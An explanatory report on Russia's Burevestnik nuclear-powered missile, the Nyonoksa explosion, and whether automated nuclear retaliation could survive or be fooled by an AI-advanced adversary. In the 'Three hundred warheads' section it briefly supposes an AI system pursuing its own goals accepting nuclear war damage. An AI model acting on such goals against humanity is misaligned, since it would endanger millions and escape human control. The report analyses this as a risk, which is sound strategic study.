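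Former arms control official William Alberque told The War Zone that leaking radiation would make the missile easy to track. That is less certain than he suggests, because the radioactive trail would show only where the missile had been, and a defender would need aircraft in the right place to sample it. The main difficulty is finding the missile early, though a long flight gives defenders more time.

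Hecla and Kemp conclude that the Burevestnik's military value lies "in the margins", chiefly as insurance against better missile defences. Russia's ballistic missiles can already reach the United States, and the Burevestnik programme has reportedly cost around $10 billion, about as much as the Bulava submarine missile. Hecla suspects that someone in the nuclear industry may have persuaded Putin to back it, or that the reactor is a step towards nuclear-powered surveillance drones.

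### The tests

Russia began testing Burevestnik around 2016. Analysts count at least 13 tests by 2019, and American intelligence reportedly considered only two of them partly successful. In a November 2017 test, the missile flew about 35 kilometres in about two minutes before it fell into the Barents Sea. Russia denied that any of the early tests had failed.

After the Nyonoksa accident, Russia renovated its launch site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. Lewis (2021), in *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, used satellite radar images to identify preparations for a launch there in August 2021. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but Russia released no footage or technical details. The Associated Press reported in *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) that many Western experts were sceptical of the missile.

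The most important claim came from General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, who told Putin that on October 21, 2025, Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on nuclear power and had manoeuvred to show that it could evade defences. His figures imply an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, which fits Hecla and Kemp's estimate of the missile's speed. This match doesn't confirm the flight, because Russian officials would know the right speed even if the missile had not flown that far.

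The Insider's *Norwegian intelligence confirms Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya test site* reports that Norway's military intelligence service confirmed the launch. Norwegian officials also said the missile flew significantly longer than before, but gave no distance or time. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile* found from aviation notices and ship positions that Russia had closed a large area of airspace around the archipelago and stationed ships along its coast. A long flight is therefore likely, but the figure of 14,000 kilometres comes only from Russia.

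Norway measured no increase in radiation. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Possible Design for Burevestnik* (2026) says universities and other monitors reported none either. It also warns that much discussion of the missile assumes success on very little evidence. But the lack of readings is weak evidence against the flight. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons from the reactor would make at least 5 terabecquerels (5 trillion radioactive decays per second) of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour of heat, so a 15-hour flight would make more than 320 terabecquerels.

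An hour after the reactor made this gas, at least 95 percent of its radioactivity would come from argon-41, which has a half-life of 1.8 hours. Only about one ten-thousandth of the argon-41 would remain after a day, and argon passes through the filters that monitoring stations use to trap particles. Clean filters in Norway are therefore compatible with a 15-hour nuclear-powered flight. They are some evidence that the core did not shed large amounts of fuel, though the wind may have carried any particles elsewhere.

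After the flight, Putin told Gerasimov to work out how Russia would use the missile and to start preparing bases for it. Lewis and another researcher, Decker Eveleth, had already used satellite images of construction to identify a probable deployment site near Vologda, about 475 kilometres north of Moscow. In May 2026 Putin said that work on Burevestnik was in its final stage, TVC reported. That August, a second aircraft used to track missiles arrived on Novaya Zemlya and ships of the kind that search for fallen missiles gathered nearby, according to *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile*. These movements suggested another test, so the final stage may still include flights.

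### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On the morning of August 8, 2019, something exploded at the Russian navy's test range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea. A fisherman saw a column of water rise about 100 metres. Instruments in Norway recorded the sound and a ground tremor.

Two pontoons later turned up on the shore. The more badly damaged one carried a broken crane, a shipping container and a yellow container resembling those that hold highly radioactive material. The *Serebryanka*, which handles nuclear waste, and the *Zvezdochka*, a salvage vessel, had been at the range. The *Zvezdochka*'s heavy cranes and two underwater robots would be useful for lifting a reactor from the seabed.

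Five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, died. They worked at the weapons institute in the closed city of Sarov and were buried there four days later. Other accounts put the toll at seven. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* counts five nuclear engineers and two service members, and an unnamed medical worker said that two of the injured died of radiation sickness on the way to Moscow.

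Ambulances took three of the injured to a hospital in Arkhangelsk experienced in treating radiation injuries. Three others went to the regional hospital, where nobody warned the staff about radiation. The staff treated them without protective clothing, and the hospital later sealed the rooms. The authorities sent exposed medical workers to Moscow for tests. One doctor tested positive for caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, but the level is unknown because medical staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

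In Severodvinsk, 47 kilometres to the east, radiation rose to between 4 and 16 times its normal level at six of eight monitoring stations. It peaked at 1.78 microsieverts an hour and returned to normal within two and a half hours, according to Roshydromet, the Russian weather service. A person who stood outdoors at the peak level for that whole time would have received about 4.5 microsieverts, less than people receive from natural sources in an average day. This estimate does not include inhaled radioactive material. Residents rushed to buy iodine, which can protect the thyroid gland.

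The danger was much greater near the platform. On August 31, a journalist measured radiation at about 15 times the natural level 150 metres from the beached pontoons. Residents said it had been four times higher a few days earlier. Nobody had fenced off the site or put up warning signs.

Several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data in the days after the explosion. Hecla and Kemp think Russia switched them off deliberately, because they lay along the expected path of the radioactive cloud. Between August 9 and 12, a Norwegian station near the Russian border detected traces of radioactive iodine. However, Norwegian stations detect it about six to eight times a year, and the authorities could not trace the source. Russian authorities announced an evacuation of Nyonoksa, then cancelled it. In November the Kremlin said it would not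 publish the results of its investigation.

### Isotope source or reactor

After initial denials that radioactive materials were involved, Rosatom said the accident happened during work on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. Such a source gets heat from the steady decay of a radioactive material, without a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split.

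The United States gave a different account that October, when the diplomat Thomas DiNanno told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He said the missile had lain on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test early in 2018. According to The War Zone, the reactor probably came from the missile lost in 2017, which fell into the Barents Sea, so it is still unclear which crash left it in the White Sea.

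The isotopes fit the American account much better. Roshydromet reported strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in Severodvinsk, in a statement it later deleted. Uranium fission produces all four. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so less than one part in 100,000 would remain after a day. It could not have survived from a flight more than a year earlier, and an isotope source would not make it in measurable amounts. A chain reaction must have taken place within hours of the reading. Rosatom's account could still be partly true if the platform also carried an isotope source.

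The weapon cannot be identified from the isotopes alone, since Poseidon also uses a small reactor. Michael Kofman, then at the Wilson Center, thought Russia was probably testing a system other than Burevestnik. But the salvage ships and the American statement point to a recovered missile. Russia's envoy in Vienna said the accident was connected with weapons Russia began developing after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which fits either weapon.

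Lifting a wrecked reactor can restart it. A small reactor of the kind Hecla and Kemp modelled has rotating drums around its core. One side of each drum absorbs neutrons, the particles that sustain a chain reaction, and the rest reflects them back into the fuel. If the drums turned or the parts shifted, enough neutrons might return to restart the reaction. Lawyers, Guns & Money considers movement of the drums the probable cause. BASIC, a London think tank, says seawater draining from the wreck could also have made the core more reactive. Heat from the reaction might then have ignited leftover rocket fuel or hydrogen, which would explain the force of the explosion.

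### The hazards of flying reactors

The Nyonoksa accident happened during a recovery, but a nuclear-powered missile is dangerous at other stages too. Its reactor contains highly enriched uranium and is only weakly radioactive before its first start, but once it has run, it is dangerous to approach. Even a successful flight therefore leaves a used reactor on the ground or the seabed, which crews must recover or leave to corrode. Poseidon has a similar problem, although deep water would shield people from its reactor. Lewis also doubts that crews could easily load a missile safely, and a fire or a fall into water might start the reactor before launch.

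A crash would be a serious local disaster, but comparisons with Chernobyl exaggerate its scale. The core would hold about 0.3 terabecquerels of caesium-137 after 15 hours at 4.3 megawatts, whereas Chernobyl released about 85,000. People near the wreckage could still receive a fatal dose, especially in the first hours, when far more short-lived isotopes would remain. If a missile on patrol carried its nuclear warhead, the warhead's conventional explosive could also scatter plutonium, as happened at Palomares.

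During flight, the missile would release radioactive argon even if its core stayed intact. A direct-cycle reactor would probably also leak gases that form when uranium splits, and hot air could wear radioactive particles off the engine. Hecla and Kemp consider these releases a hazard to anyone living near a test route.

Deployment need not increase these dangers much. Russia could keep the missiles in sealed launch canisters with their reactors off, as it could keep Poseidons aboard submarines, and fly only one or two a year for practice. Keeping even one missile always in the air would be a much larger change, requiring about 88 flights a year if each lasted 100 hours. The table is based on 15-hour practice flights, the release rate Hecla and Kemp calculated, and a crash outside the planned landing area on one flight in ten. That crash rate is optimistic compared with the early tests.

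| Use of the missile | Flights a year | Hours in the air | Expected crashes a year | Radioactive gas released (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long test | 1 | 15 | 0.1 | 320 |
| Alert on the ground with two practice flights | 2 | 30 | 0.2 | 650 |
| One missile always on patrol | 88 | 8,760 | 9 | 188,000 |

Even if only one flight in a hundred crashed, a constant patrol would lose almost one reactor a year. Russia has not announced such patrols, and the history of the American B-52 flights suggests that Russia would struggle to continue them after a few accidents.

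Patrols would also create a risk not listed in the table. Hecla and Kemp point out that a neighbouring country might shoot down a stray missile to protect its people. Russia might mistake that for an attack on its nuclear forces, and the neighbour might mistake the missile for the start of a Russian attack. Either mistake would be most dangerous in a crisis, when Russia would have the strongest reason to get its missiles into the air.

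A mistaken nuclear launch could kill far more people than Burevestnik crashes. Suppose Burevestnik accidents killed ten people every year, more than died at Nyonoksa, and a mistaken launch led to a war that killed 50 million. Raising the chance of that war by one in 5 million a year would add as many expected deaths as the accidents. If the chance were one in 10,000 a year, the war would cause 5,000 expected deaths a year, 500 times as many as the accidents. These numbers are only illustrations, but the weapon's effect on the chance of war matters more than its pollution.

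If Russian leaders trusted Burevestnik to get through American defences, they would have less reason to launch their silo missiles on an uncertain warning. But their submarines at sea already provide much of the same assurance without flying a reactor. Early launches and patrols would also create new events that both sides could misread. Hecla and Kemp call the net effect ambiguous. It would probably be harmful if Russia flew the missiles in a crisis, and small if it kept them in their canisters.

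## Whether a superhuman adversary could defeat automated retaliation

Poseidon and Burevestnik could help only with the last step of retaliation, getting a weapon past an enemy's defences. Before that, a state has to sense the attack, decide to respond, transmit the order and launch. An adversary that blocks any of the five steps stops the weapons that depend on it. If it had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking each step, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

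But some nuclear states have more than one chain. A British submarine commander can open the prime minister's letter even if every command post is destroyed, and senior American commanders may still hold predelegated launch authority. With a second, independent chain as fragile as the first, the chance that at least one works would rise to 83 percent. A dead hand therefore makes retaliation more certain if a state adds it to its existing chains, but not necessarily if it replaces them.

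### What an adversary would have to do

Launch on warning depends on a few satellites and radars, which a capable adversary might blind or avoid. An attack is much harder to hide from a system that waits for nuclear explosions, because simple instruments can detect an explosion from many places at once. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States also carries explosion detectors on its GPS satellites.

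An adversary might do better to disarm the state without nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, warn that AI-assisted surveillance, stealthy drones and very fast conventional missiles could together put even mobile launchers and submarines at some risk. The attacker might also expect its victim to hesitate before answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Automation would remove that hesitation, but a system that requires nuclear explosions before it launches, as Perimeter does by most accounts, would not respond to a conventional attack. The state could let loss of contact with its leaders alone trigger a launch, but then a failed cable or power supply might start a nuclear war.

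If officers decide whether to launch, an adversary would have to kill them, isolate them or talk them out of launching. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay first published on Substack, predicts that advanced AI would be very good at persuading a leader who had no AI to consult. Leaders whose own AI systems checked the arguments would be harder to manipulate. Nobody can talk a program with fixed rules out of launching, but the program has to identify which country to launch at. Pimpale points out that the attacker's identity could be unclear in a surprise attack if three countries were able to mount one, although a country far ahead of the others in AI would be the obvious suspect.

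A program that learned its rules from examples would also be vulnerable to false inputs and limited by scarce training data, the weaknesses that critics of an American dead hand described. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites both weaknesses and concludes that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine.

To stop an order to retaliate from reaching nuclear forces, an adversary would have to block every route. Submarines are the hardest forces to reach because few signals penetrate seawater, and Pimpale concludes that an adversary could probably delay their response. Silos are easier to reach because a state can cheaply bury many separate cables to them. With enough cables, destroying the silos would cost an attacker less than destroying the cables.

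Delay does less harm to a dead hand than to launch on warning. If an order to launch on warning arrives half an hour late, the silos may be gone. A dead hand can send its order an hour late to whatever weapons have survived, although the adversary would have had another hour to find and destroy those weapons. Under the stricter system that Goldstein and Salib imagine, which launches unless someone regularly cancels it, an adversary that cut communications would trigger a launch. To prevent one, it would need the codes to keep the cancellations coming.

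To prevent a launch, an adversary would have to destroy or disable nearly all of a state's nuclear weapons at about the same time. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible case, because launchers are then in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. In a crisis, the defending state would disperse its forces. A dead hand that leaders switch on only in a crisis, like the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, would be off during such an attack, when the weapons are easiest to destroy.

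Any missile that launched would still have to get past missile defences. Pimpale gives each of the 44 American interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting, so they would stop about 24 warheads if each targeted a different one. Automatic launch might help missiles get through, because one broadcast order could fire all the surviving missiles together, and defences are less effective against many missiles at once than against a few at a time.

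### Making the owner switch it off

An adversary could also defeat an automated system by making the owner distrust it enough to switch it off. Pimpale thinks an adversary is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but could exploit software flaws to confuse it, delay it or reduce confidence in it. Reducing confidence takes a much less successful attack than disabling the system does. An intruder who got into one unimportant computer, and let the owner find out, might make the owner doubt all the others.

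Even a little doubt about a dead hand's safety might make it not worth keeping. In the simple model used earlier to compare strikes with hedges, a dead hand that raised the chance of retaliation from 80 to 95 percent reduced its owner's expected loss by 4.5. A mistaken launch would mean a loss of 1,000, and the risk would last 20 years, so the system is worth having only if it adds less than about a 1 in 4,400 chance of a mistaken launch each year. Nobody could measure a chance that small, even in a system that worked perfectly, so almost any sign of an intruder could push the owner's estimate above it.

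A state in a weaker position would tolerate more doubt about its dead hand. If it had only a 10 percent chance of retaliating without the system, the system would be worth keeping until the added risk reached about 1 in 780 a year. Causing distrust of the system would therefore work best against states that have other ways to retaliate, which are also the states that lose least by switching it off.

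Switching off the automated system would not leave its owner defenceless, because people would again decide whether to retaliate. The adversary would gain most if this happened during a crisis, when the owner had no time to arrange an alternative. If the owner discovered an intrusion in peacetime, it would also learn what to repair. The adversary would risk triggering a launch by tampering with the system, even if it meant only to cause doubt.

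### The case that AI could do it

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a country with the equivalent of a billion scientists, all more capable than any person, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the rival's territory to locate and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival had. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance and that a few months might be enough.

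His main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But the coalition didn't have to destroy every Iraqi tank to win, whereas a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every weapon. The coalition's hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers was closer to a disarming strike. The US Air Force's official survey later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, as opposed to a decoy or an ordinary truck. AI would make such a search easier, but the Gulf War is poor evidence that a general lead in technology is enough for a disarming strike.

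Pimpale makes a more modest assumption, that AI in the mid-2030s can do most office work and programming but is not superintelligent. It would make known technologies cheap enough for a country to disarm a rival. He argues that satellite surveillance, accurate missiles and space-based interceptors have all existed in some form, and that cost has been the main obstacle to building enough of them. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare. More accurate missiles might also allow smaller warheads, which would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he thinks leaders would find such an attack easier to contemplate.

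His argument depends on missile defence. Finding and destroying the weapons would always leave a few missiles, perhaps a few dozen, which defences would have to stop. They might manage this even if they could not stop an intact arsenal. He suggests a network of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, supported by thousands on the ground.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 reliably, because the interceptors are spread around the whole planet and only a few are near any one launch. By that measure, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. The essay adds that missiles with a faster boost would require many times more interceptors. If a Russian missile needed five times as many, 100,000 could stop about a dozen. The ground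 interceptors would add to this, but Pimpale's margin is small if the owner can launch its surviving missiles at once.

The essay considers it unlikely that an attacker could find and destroy a whole arsenal, but plausible that a combination of attack and defence could succeed. It also describes a way to bypass the retaliation system. A country with a huge industrial and military lead could make a series of limited demands, each too small to justify a nuclear response, until its rival had little left to defend. A dead hand could not respond because it would have no attack to detect. The stronger country would have difficulty knowing which demand would provoke retaliation. The essay notes that leaders sometimes absorb a great deal and sometimes overreact to a minor provocation.

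An automated system's value depends on its owner's ability to keep improving it, so the essay's predictions differ by country. China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to build better ones. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay expects a richer rival to outgrow Russia until Russia becomes vulnerable to political collapse. Smaller nuclear states are the easiest to disarm.

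### The case that it could not

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main argument in the 80,000 Hours interview is that an attacker would have to do many difficult things at once, with no margin for error. A navy hunting submarines would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, which commercial shipping is making noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A sensor network covering every ocean would need sensors close to the rival's coast, where the rival could sabotage them.

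The defender's countermeasures can be much cheaper than the attacker's sensors. For example, a navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Decoy trucks give the attacker more targets to watch and make each detection harder to trust. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

One historical exception to this confidence is that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says it could track almost all of them. Winter-Levy agrees that the Soviet Union adapted slowly, but says the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. Even if Pimpale is right, the Soviet Union still had its land-based missiles. The episode shows that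 one part of a state's nuclear force can stay vulnerable for years, which is why states keep several.

AI might help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises an argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. An attacker's software would then have to see through fakes that other software had designed to fool it. Lalwani adds that an attacker could never be sure it had succeeded. She imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether he would believe it.

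Goldstein and Salib argue that the simplicity of nuclear weapons helps protect them from a superhuman adversary. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. The weapons have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume that it can do anything. They still think an adversary could target the systems that transmit launch orders.

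That exception matters a great deal for automated retaliation. An adversary would find very little to hack on a submarine that keeps its retaliation orders in a letter in its safe. A dead hand needs sensors, communications and a way to combine their reports, and each addition makes it less like the simple weapon Goldstein and Salib have in mind. Their argument therefore supports automation only if the machinery is as simple as the weapons it controls. A few instruments wired to fixed rules would come much closer to meeting that condition than a program that interprets satellite data.

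Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives a state new military advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals could be vulnerable for a time, and might not notice if the advantage lay only in software. But the arguments for a successful disarming strike rely on missile defence to stop the weapons that the software misses, and nobody can hide thousands of interceptors. Pimpale allows three to five years to build the defences and concedes that they would be conspicuous. A rival that failed to notice the software advantage would probably still have time to respond to a complete disarming capability.

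That reassurance would be weaker if AI also sped up construction, or if a leader were prepared to attack without good defences. Winter-Levy expects political and institutional obstacles to slow even a country that made a sudden breakthrough, since it could not rely on new systems until it had tested them and changed its military plans.

### Evidence from cyber operations

AI has advanced further in software than in submarine detection or missile defence, so the parts of a retaliation system that depend on computers are the most exposed. Pimpale calls cyber operations the area where AI could help an attacker most directly. Much of the software in nuclear command systems is old and, he argues, almost certainly contains flaws. In his June 2026 article, he cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration that AI can find such flaws. However, he thinks an outright takeover of a warning system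 is unlikely.

Researchers usually measure AI hacking on practice networks, which the AI can reach from the start and attack again after a failure, and which often have no staff watching for intruders. A military command system may have no connection to the internet, run software that outsiders have never seen, and have a security team that would treat an intrusion as a possible act of war. Good results on a practice network are strong evidence that AI can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software, but much weaker evidence about whether it could reach an isolated system, and almost no evidence about whether it could disable one at a chosen minute.

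Isolating a computer system from the internet does not guarantee its safety. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program by getting into machines that had no internet connection. However, it damaged only some of the centrifuges, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Partial success was useful to whoever built the worm, but against a nuclear command system it could leave the attacker facing retaliation. Similarly, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would be unlikely to disable all of them, which could leave dozens of warheads usable.

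More recent operations are hard to interpret. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites and its January 2026 operation in Venezuela. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and both attacks combined cyber operations with conventional force.

The attacker would also have trouble testing its attack, a problem that better AI can only partly solve. Winter-Levy says the attacker would have to practise on a model of the rival's network, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a highly secret system. Staying inside the real network for months would risk discovery. The defender can test the real network whenever it likes, and can use AI to look for flaws before an attacker finds them. This advantage helps little if the defender is afraid to change old software that works, or if its AI is years behind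 the attacker's.

### Three hundred warheads

Aschenbrenner supports his case for missile defence with Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. Suppose a state has 300 deliverable warheads, and an adversary has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, whether on the ground or in flight. On average, three warheads would arrive. If the chances are independent, the probability that none arrives is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent.

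To have an even chance of stopping every warhead, the adversary would have to stop each one 99.77 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, it would need 99.98 percent. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of the warheads and a defence that stopped 90 percent of the rest would together stop 99 percent. Pimpale emphasises the combination for this reason, but each further step towards certainty is harder than the one before.

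In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a country able to destroy 295 of 300 missiles would face a very different decision from one that expected all 300 to arrive. She is right, but no one could guarantee destroying exactly 295. If each missile had the same independent chance of surviving, an attacker that expected five to survive would usually face between one and nine, with less than a 1 percent chance of facing none.

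Real warheads can fail together because many depend on the same network and 100 or more may share a submarine. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how much this matters. In the network rows, the adversary still has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead if the launch order gets through. In the submarine rows, every warhead on a surviving submarine arrives.

| Situation | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
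|---|---|---|
| Each warhead stopped independently | 3 | 5% |
| One network carries every order; adversary has a 50% chance of disabling it | 1.5 | 52% |
| One network carries every order; adversary has a 90% chance of disabling it | 0.3 | 90% |
| Two separate networks, either of which is enough; 90% chance of disabling each | 0.6 | 82% |
| Three submarines carry 100 warheads each; 99% chance of sinking each | 3 | 97% |
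| The same submarines, but one program finds them all and has a 10% chance of missing all three | 33 | 87% |

A shared network changes the result far more than a better interceptor would. An adversary with a 90 percent chance of disabling the network is very likely to escape retaliation altogether. To do as well by intercepting warheads individually, it would need a 99.97 percent chance of stopping each one. A dead hand that became the only route for launch orders would create the same shared point of failure. The second network in the table helps only modestly because the adversary is assumed to be so good at disabling networks. If it had a 50 percent chance of disabling each, two networks would reduce its chance of escaping retaliation to about 29 percent.

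The attacker can also have a shared failure. If one program locates every submarine, a decoy that works against it once may work every time. In the last row, the attacker would usually escape unharmed, but about one time in eight it would suffer at least 100 nuclear explosions. An AI system that was very good on average could still produce this result, and its owner might not know about the flaw.

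An attacker could not practice on the real targets to find flaws in its method. To be 95 percent confident that a method works at least 99 percent of the time, it would need about 300 independent successes in a row. It could run millions of simulations, and AI would improve them, but they would test the method only against decoys and tricks that the programmers had thought of.

Whether a leader would accept these odds depends on what the leader values. According to the author's reply to a reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a democracy would attack only if it were almost certain to escape a catastrophic response. An authoritarian government might accept more damage, and so might an AI system pursuing its own goals, especially if automated industry could rebuild what the war destroyed.

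### Detonating the weapons at home

If an adversary could stop nearly every weapon in flight, a state might instead threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile where it lies, as Goldstein and Salib describe. The weapons would not have to be launched or get past defenses, but they would still have to survive until the state had detected the attack, decided to retaliate and transmitted the order.

The weakest point of Goldstein and Salib's threat is its reliance on nuclear winter. The explosions themselves would not cool the climate much. Studies that predict a nuclear winter assume that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Scientists disagree about how much would burn and how much soot would rise high enough. Detonating a stockpile in a remote desert or on an Arctic island would burn very little, so even the more alarming estimates do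 not directly apply. Nuclear states exploded hundreds of weapons in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, mostly in remote places, without causing a nuclear winter, although the comparison is imperfect because the tests were spread over decades.

A state could put the stockpile near its own cities or forests to produce more smoke, but its people would be the first to die. Its rival's scientists might also consider the threatened climate effect exaggerated. Even so, a rival that put the chance of a global famine at 10 percent might hold back. But a rival with much better AI might be more confident in its own climate models, and if they predicted a mild effect, the threat would no longer deter it.

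Radioactive fallout is a more dependable threat than cold, at least over short distances. The Substack essay mentions a "salted" bomb, which contains added material that becomes intensely radioactive when the bomb explodes. Pimpale says most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the United States and China are too far apart for local fallout from one to reach the other. He estimates that between tens of thousands and millions of people would die in the rival country, depending on the number of bombs and how well people protected themselves. The rival would also have time to prepare, because the threat deters only if the state announces it. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn proposed sorting food into five grades of contamination, with the cleanest reserved for children and pregnant women.

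The threat would be more serious between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where wind could carry dangerous fallout across the border within hours. But even there, a state could probably do as much harm with an ordinary short-range weapon, unless its rival's defences were nearly perfect. Pimpale adds that the bombs would be large, fixed and publicly known, so an adversary could try to destroy them before they went off. Other countries would gain nothing from the bombs and might impose sanctions to get them removed.

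## How an automated retaliation system could launch by mistake

Positive control is a command system's ability to carry out an authorised launch, and negative control is its ability to prevent any other launch. Johnson (2023) argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that automating retaliation would add ways for both to fail. Positive control would fail if an adversary disabled the automated system, and negative control would fail if the system ordered a launch when nobody had attacked.

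*False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, 2016) uses a fault tree, which works back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it, to show how Russia's Perimeter system might launch by mistake. For this to happen, Russian leaders must believe they are in a crisis and switch Perimeter on, the system must register false signs of a nuclear attack, and the officer in the bunker must let the launch go ahead. A system that was always on could launch by mistake even when there was no crisis.

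### What could look like an attack

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 were all reports of missiles, so they could not have triggered a system that waits for explosions. But instruments that detect explosions can also be wrong. In October 1990 an asteroid exploded above the central Pacific with the energy of more than 1,000 tons of TNT. American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight explosions of at least this size happen each year.

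At that rate, a meteor would explode over Russia about every four years, but within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. Most explode so high up that instruments on the ground would barely detect them. Meteors leave no radioactivity, so a system that required radiation as well as light and pressure would not respond to one.

On October 23, 2010, the US Air Force lost contact with 50 of its land-based missiles for 45 minutes even though nobody had attacked, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). In a nuclear crisis, such a failure can be treated as evidence of an attack. NORAD was once so worried about sabotage that it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack.

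Conventional fighting could also cut the links. *Escalation through Entanglement* examines satellites and other systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might attack one to win a conventional battle, and its rival might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

Someone other than the supposed attacker could set off a real nuclear explosion. In Barrett's hypothetical scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Washington during a standoff between Russia and NATO, and another near Moscow two minutes later. The Moscow explosion trips Perimeter's sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, which cyberattacks and heavy traffic have already weakened. The officer in the bunker feels the blast and sees that every condition for a launch is met, but does not know that Washington has been hit too.

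A third country could also attack Russia and have its attack mistaken for an American one. Barrett points out that China, for example, would probably strike communications at about the same time as it set off explosions, and Perimeter would count this combination as evidence of an American attack. A country or group might also want to deceive the system. In 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military networks with an infected flash drive. Shanahan adds that an adversary could fabricate video of leaders speaking in a crisis. A dead hand that relied only on physical instruments would not react to a fake video, but the leaders who decide whether to switch it on might.

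Software can also cause a false alarm while working as its programmers intended. In October 1960 a computer at the new American warning radar in Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the programmers had not allowed for. Officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Shanahan warns that several AI programs working together could produce results nobody designed, and that one program's error could spread to the others.

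Two automated systems could also escalate by reacting to each other. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same biology book. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first's, so both prices kept rising. The higher one passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Similarly, if two nuclear warning programs each raised their own side's alert level when the other side's rose, they could turn a routine exercise into a crisis.

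Systems like Perimeter would not respond to each other's alerts, because they launch only after detecting explosions. But if one launched by mistake, its warheads could create the conditions for the other to launch. With two such systems, the risk of a first mistake would be about twice as high as with one, and the second system might retaliate even if the first country's surviving leaders were trying to explain the error.

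### How often a trigger would be genuine

Suppose a dead hand launches only when three conditions hold: instruments report nuclear explosions, the country's leaders are silent, and the main command post is silent. In any month without an attack, each condition has a 1 percent chance of seeming to hold. A real attack meets all three 95 percent of the time. All numbers in this example are invented.

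If the errors are independent, all three happen together once in a million months. But one event could cause all of them, as the Moscow bomb almost does in Barrett's scenario. If such an event happens once in a thousand months, the chance of a false trigger rises to about one in a thousand a month. Better instruments that made each condition ten times less likely to appear falsely would then barely help, because they would reduce the independent risk to one in a billion but leave the total at about one in a thousand.

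The chance that a trigger is genuine also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If each of 100,000 months of grave crisis carried a 1 percent chance of a real attack, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect about 950. It would also produce about 99 false triggers in the other 99,000 months, so about 91 percent of all triggers would be genuine. In 100,000 ordinary months with only one real attack, the system would probably detect that attack but would also produce about 100 false triggers, so fewer than 1 percent of its triggers would be genuine.

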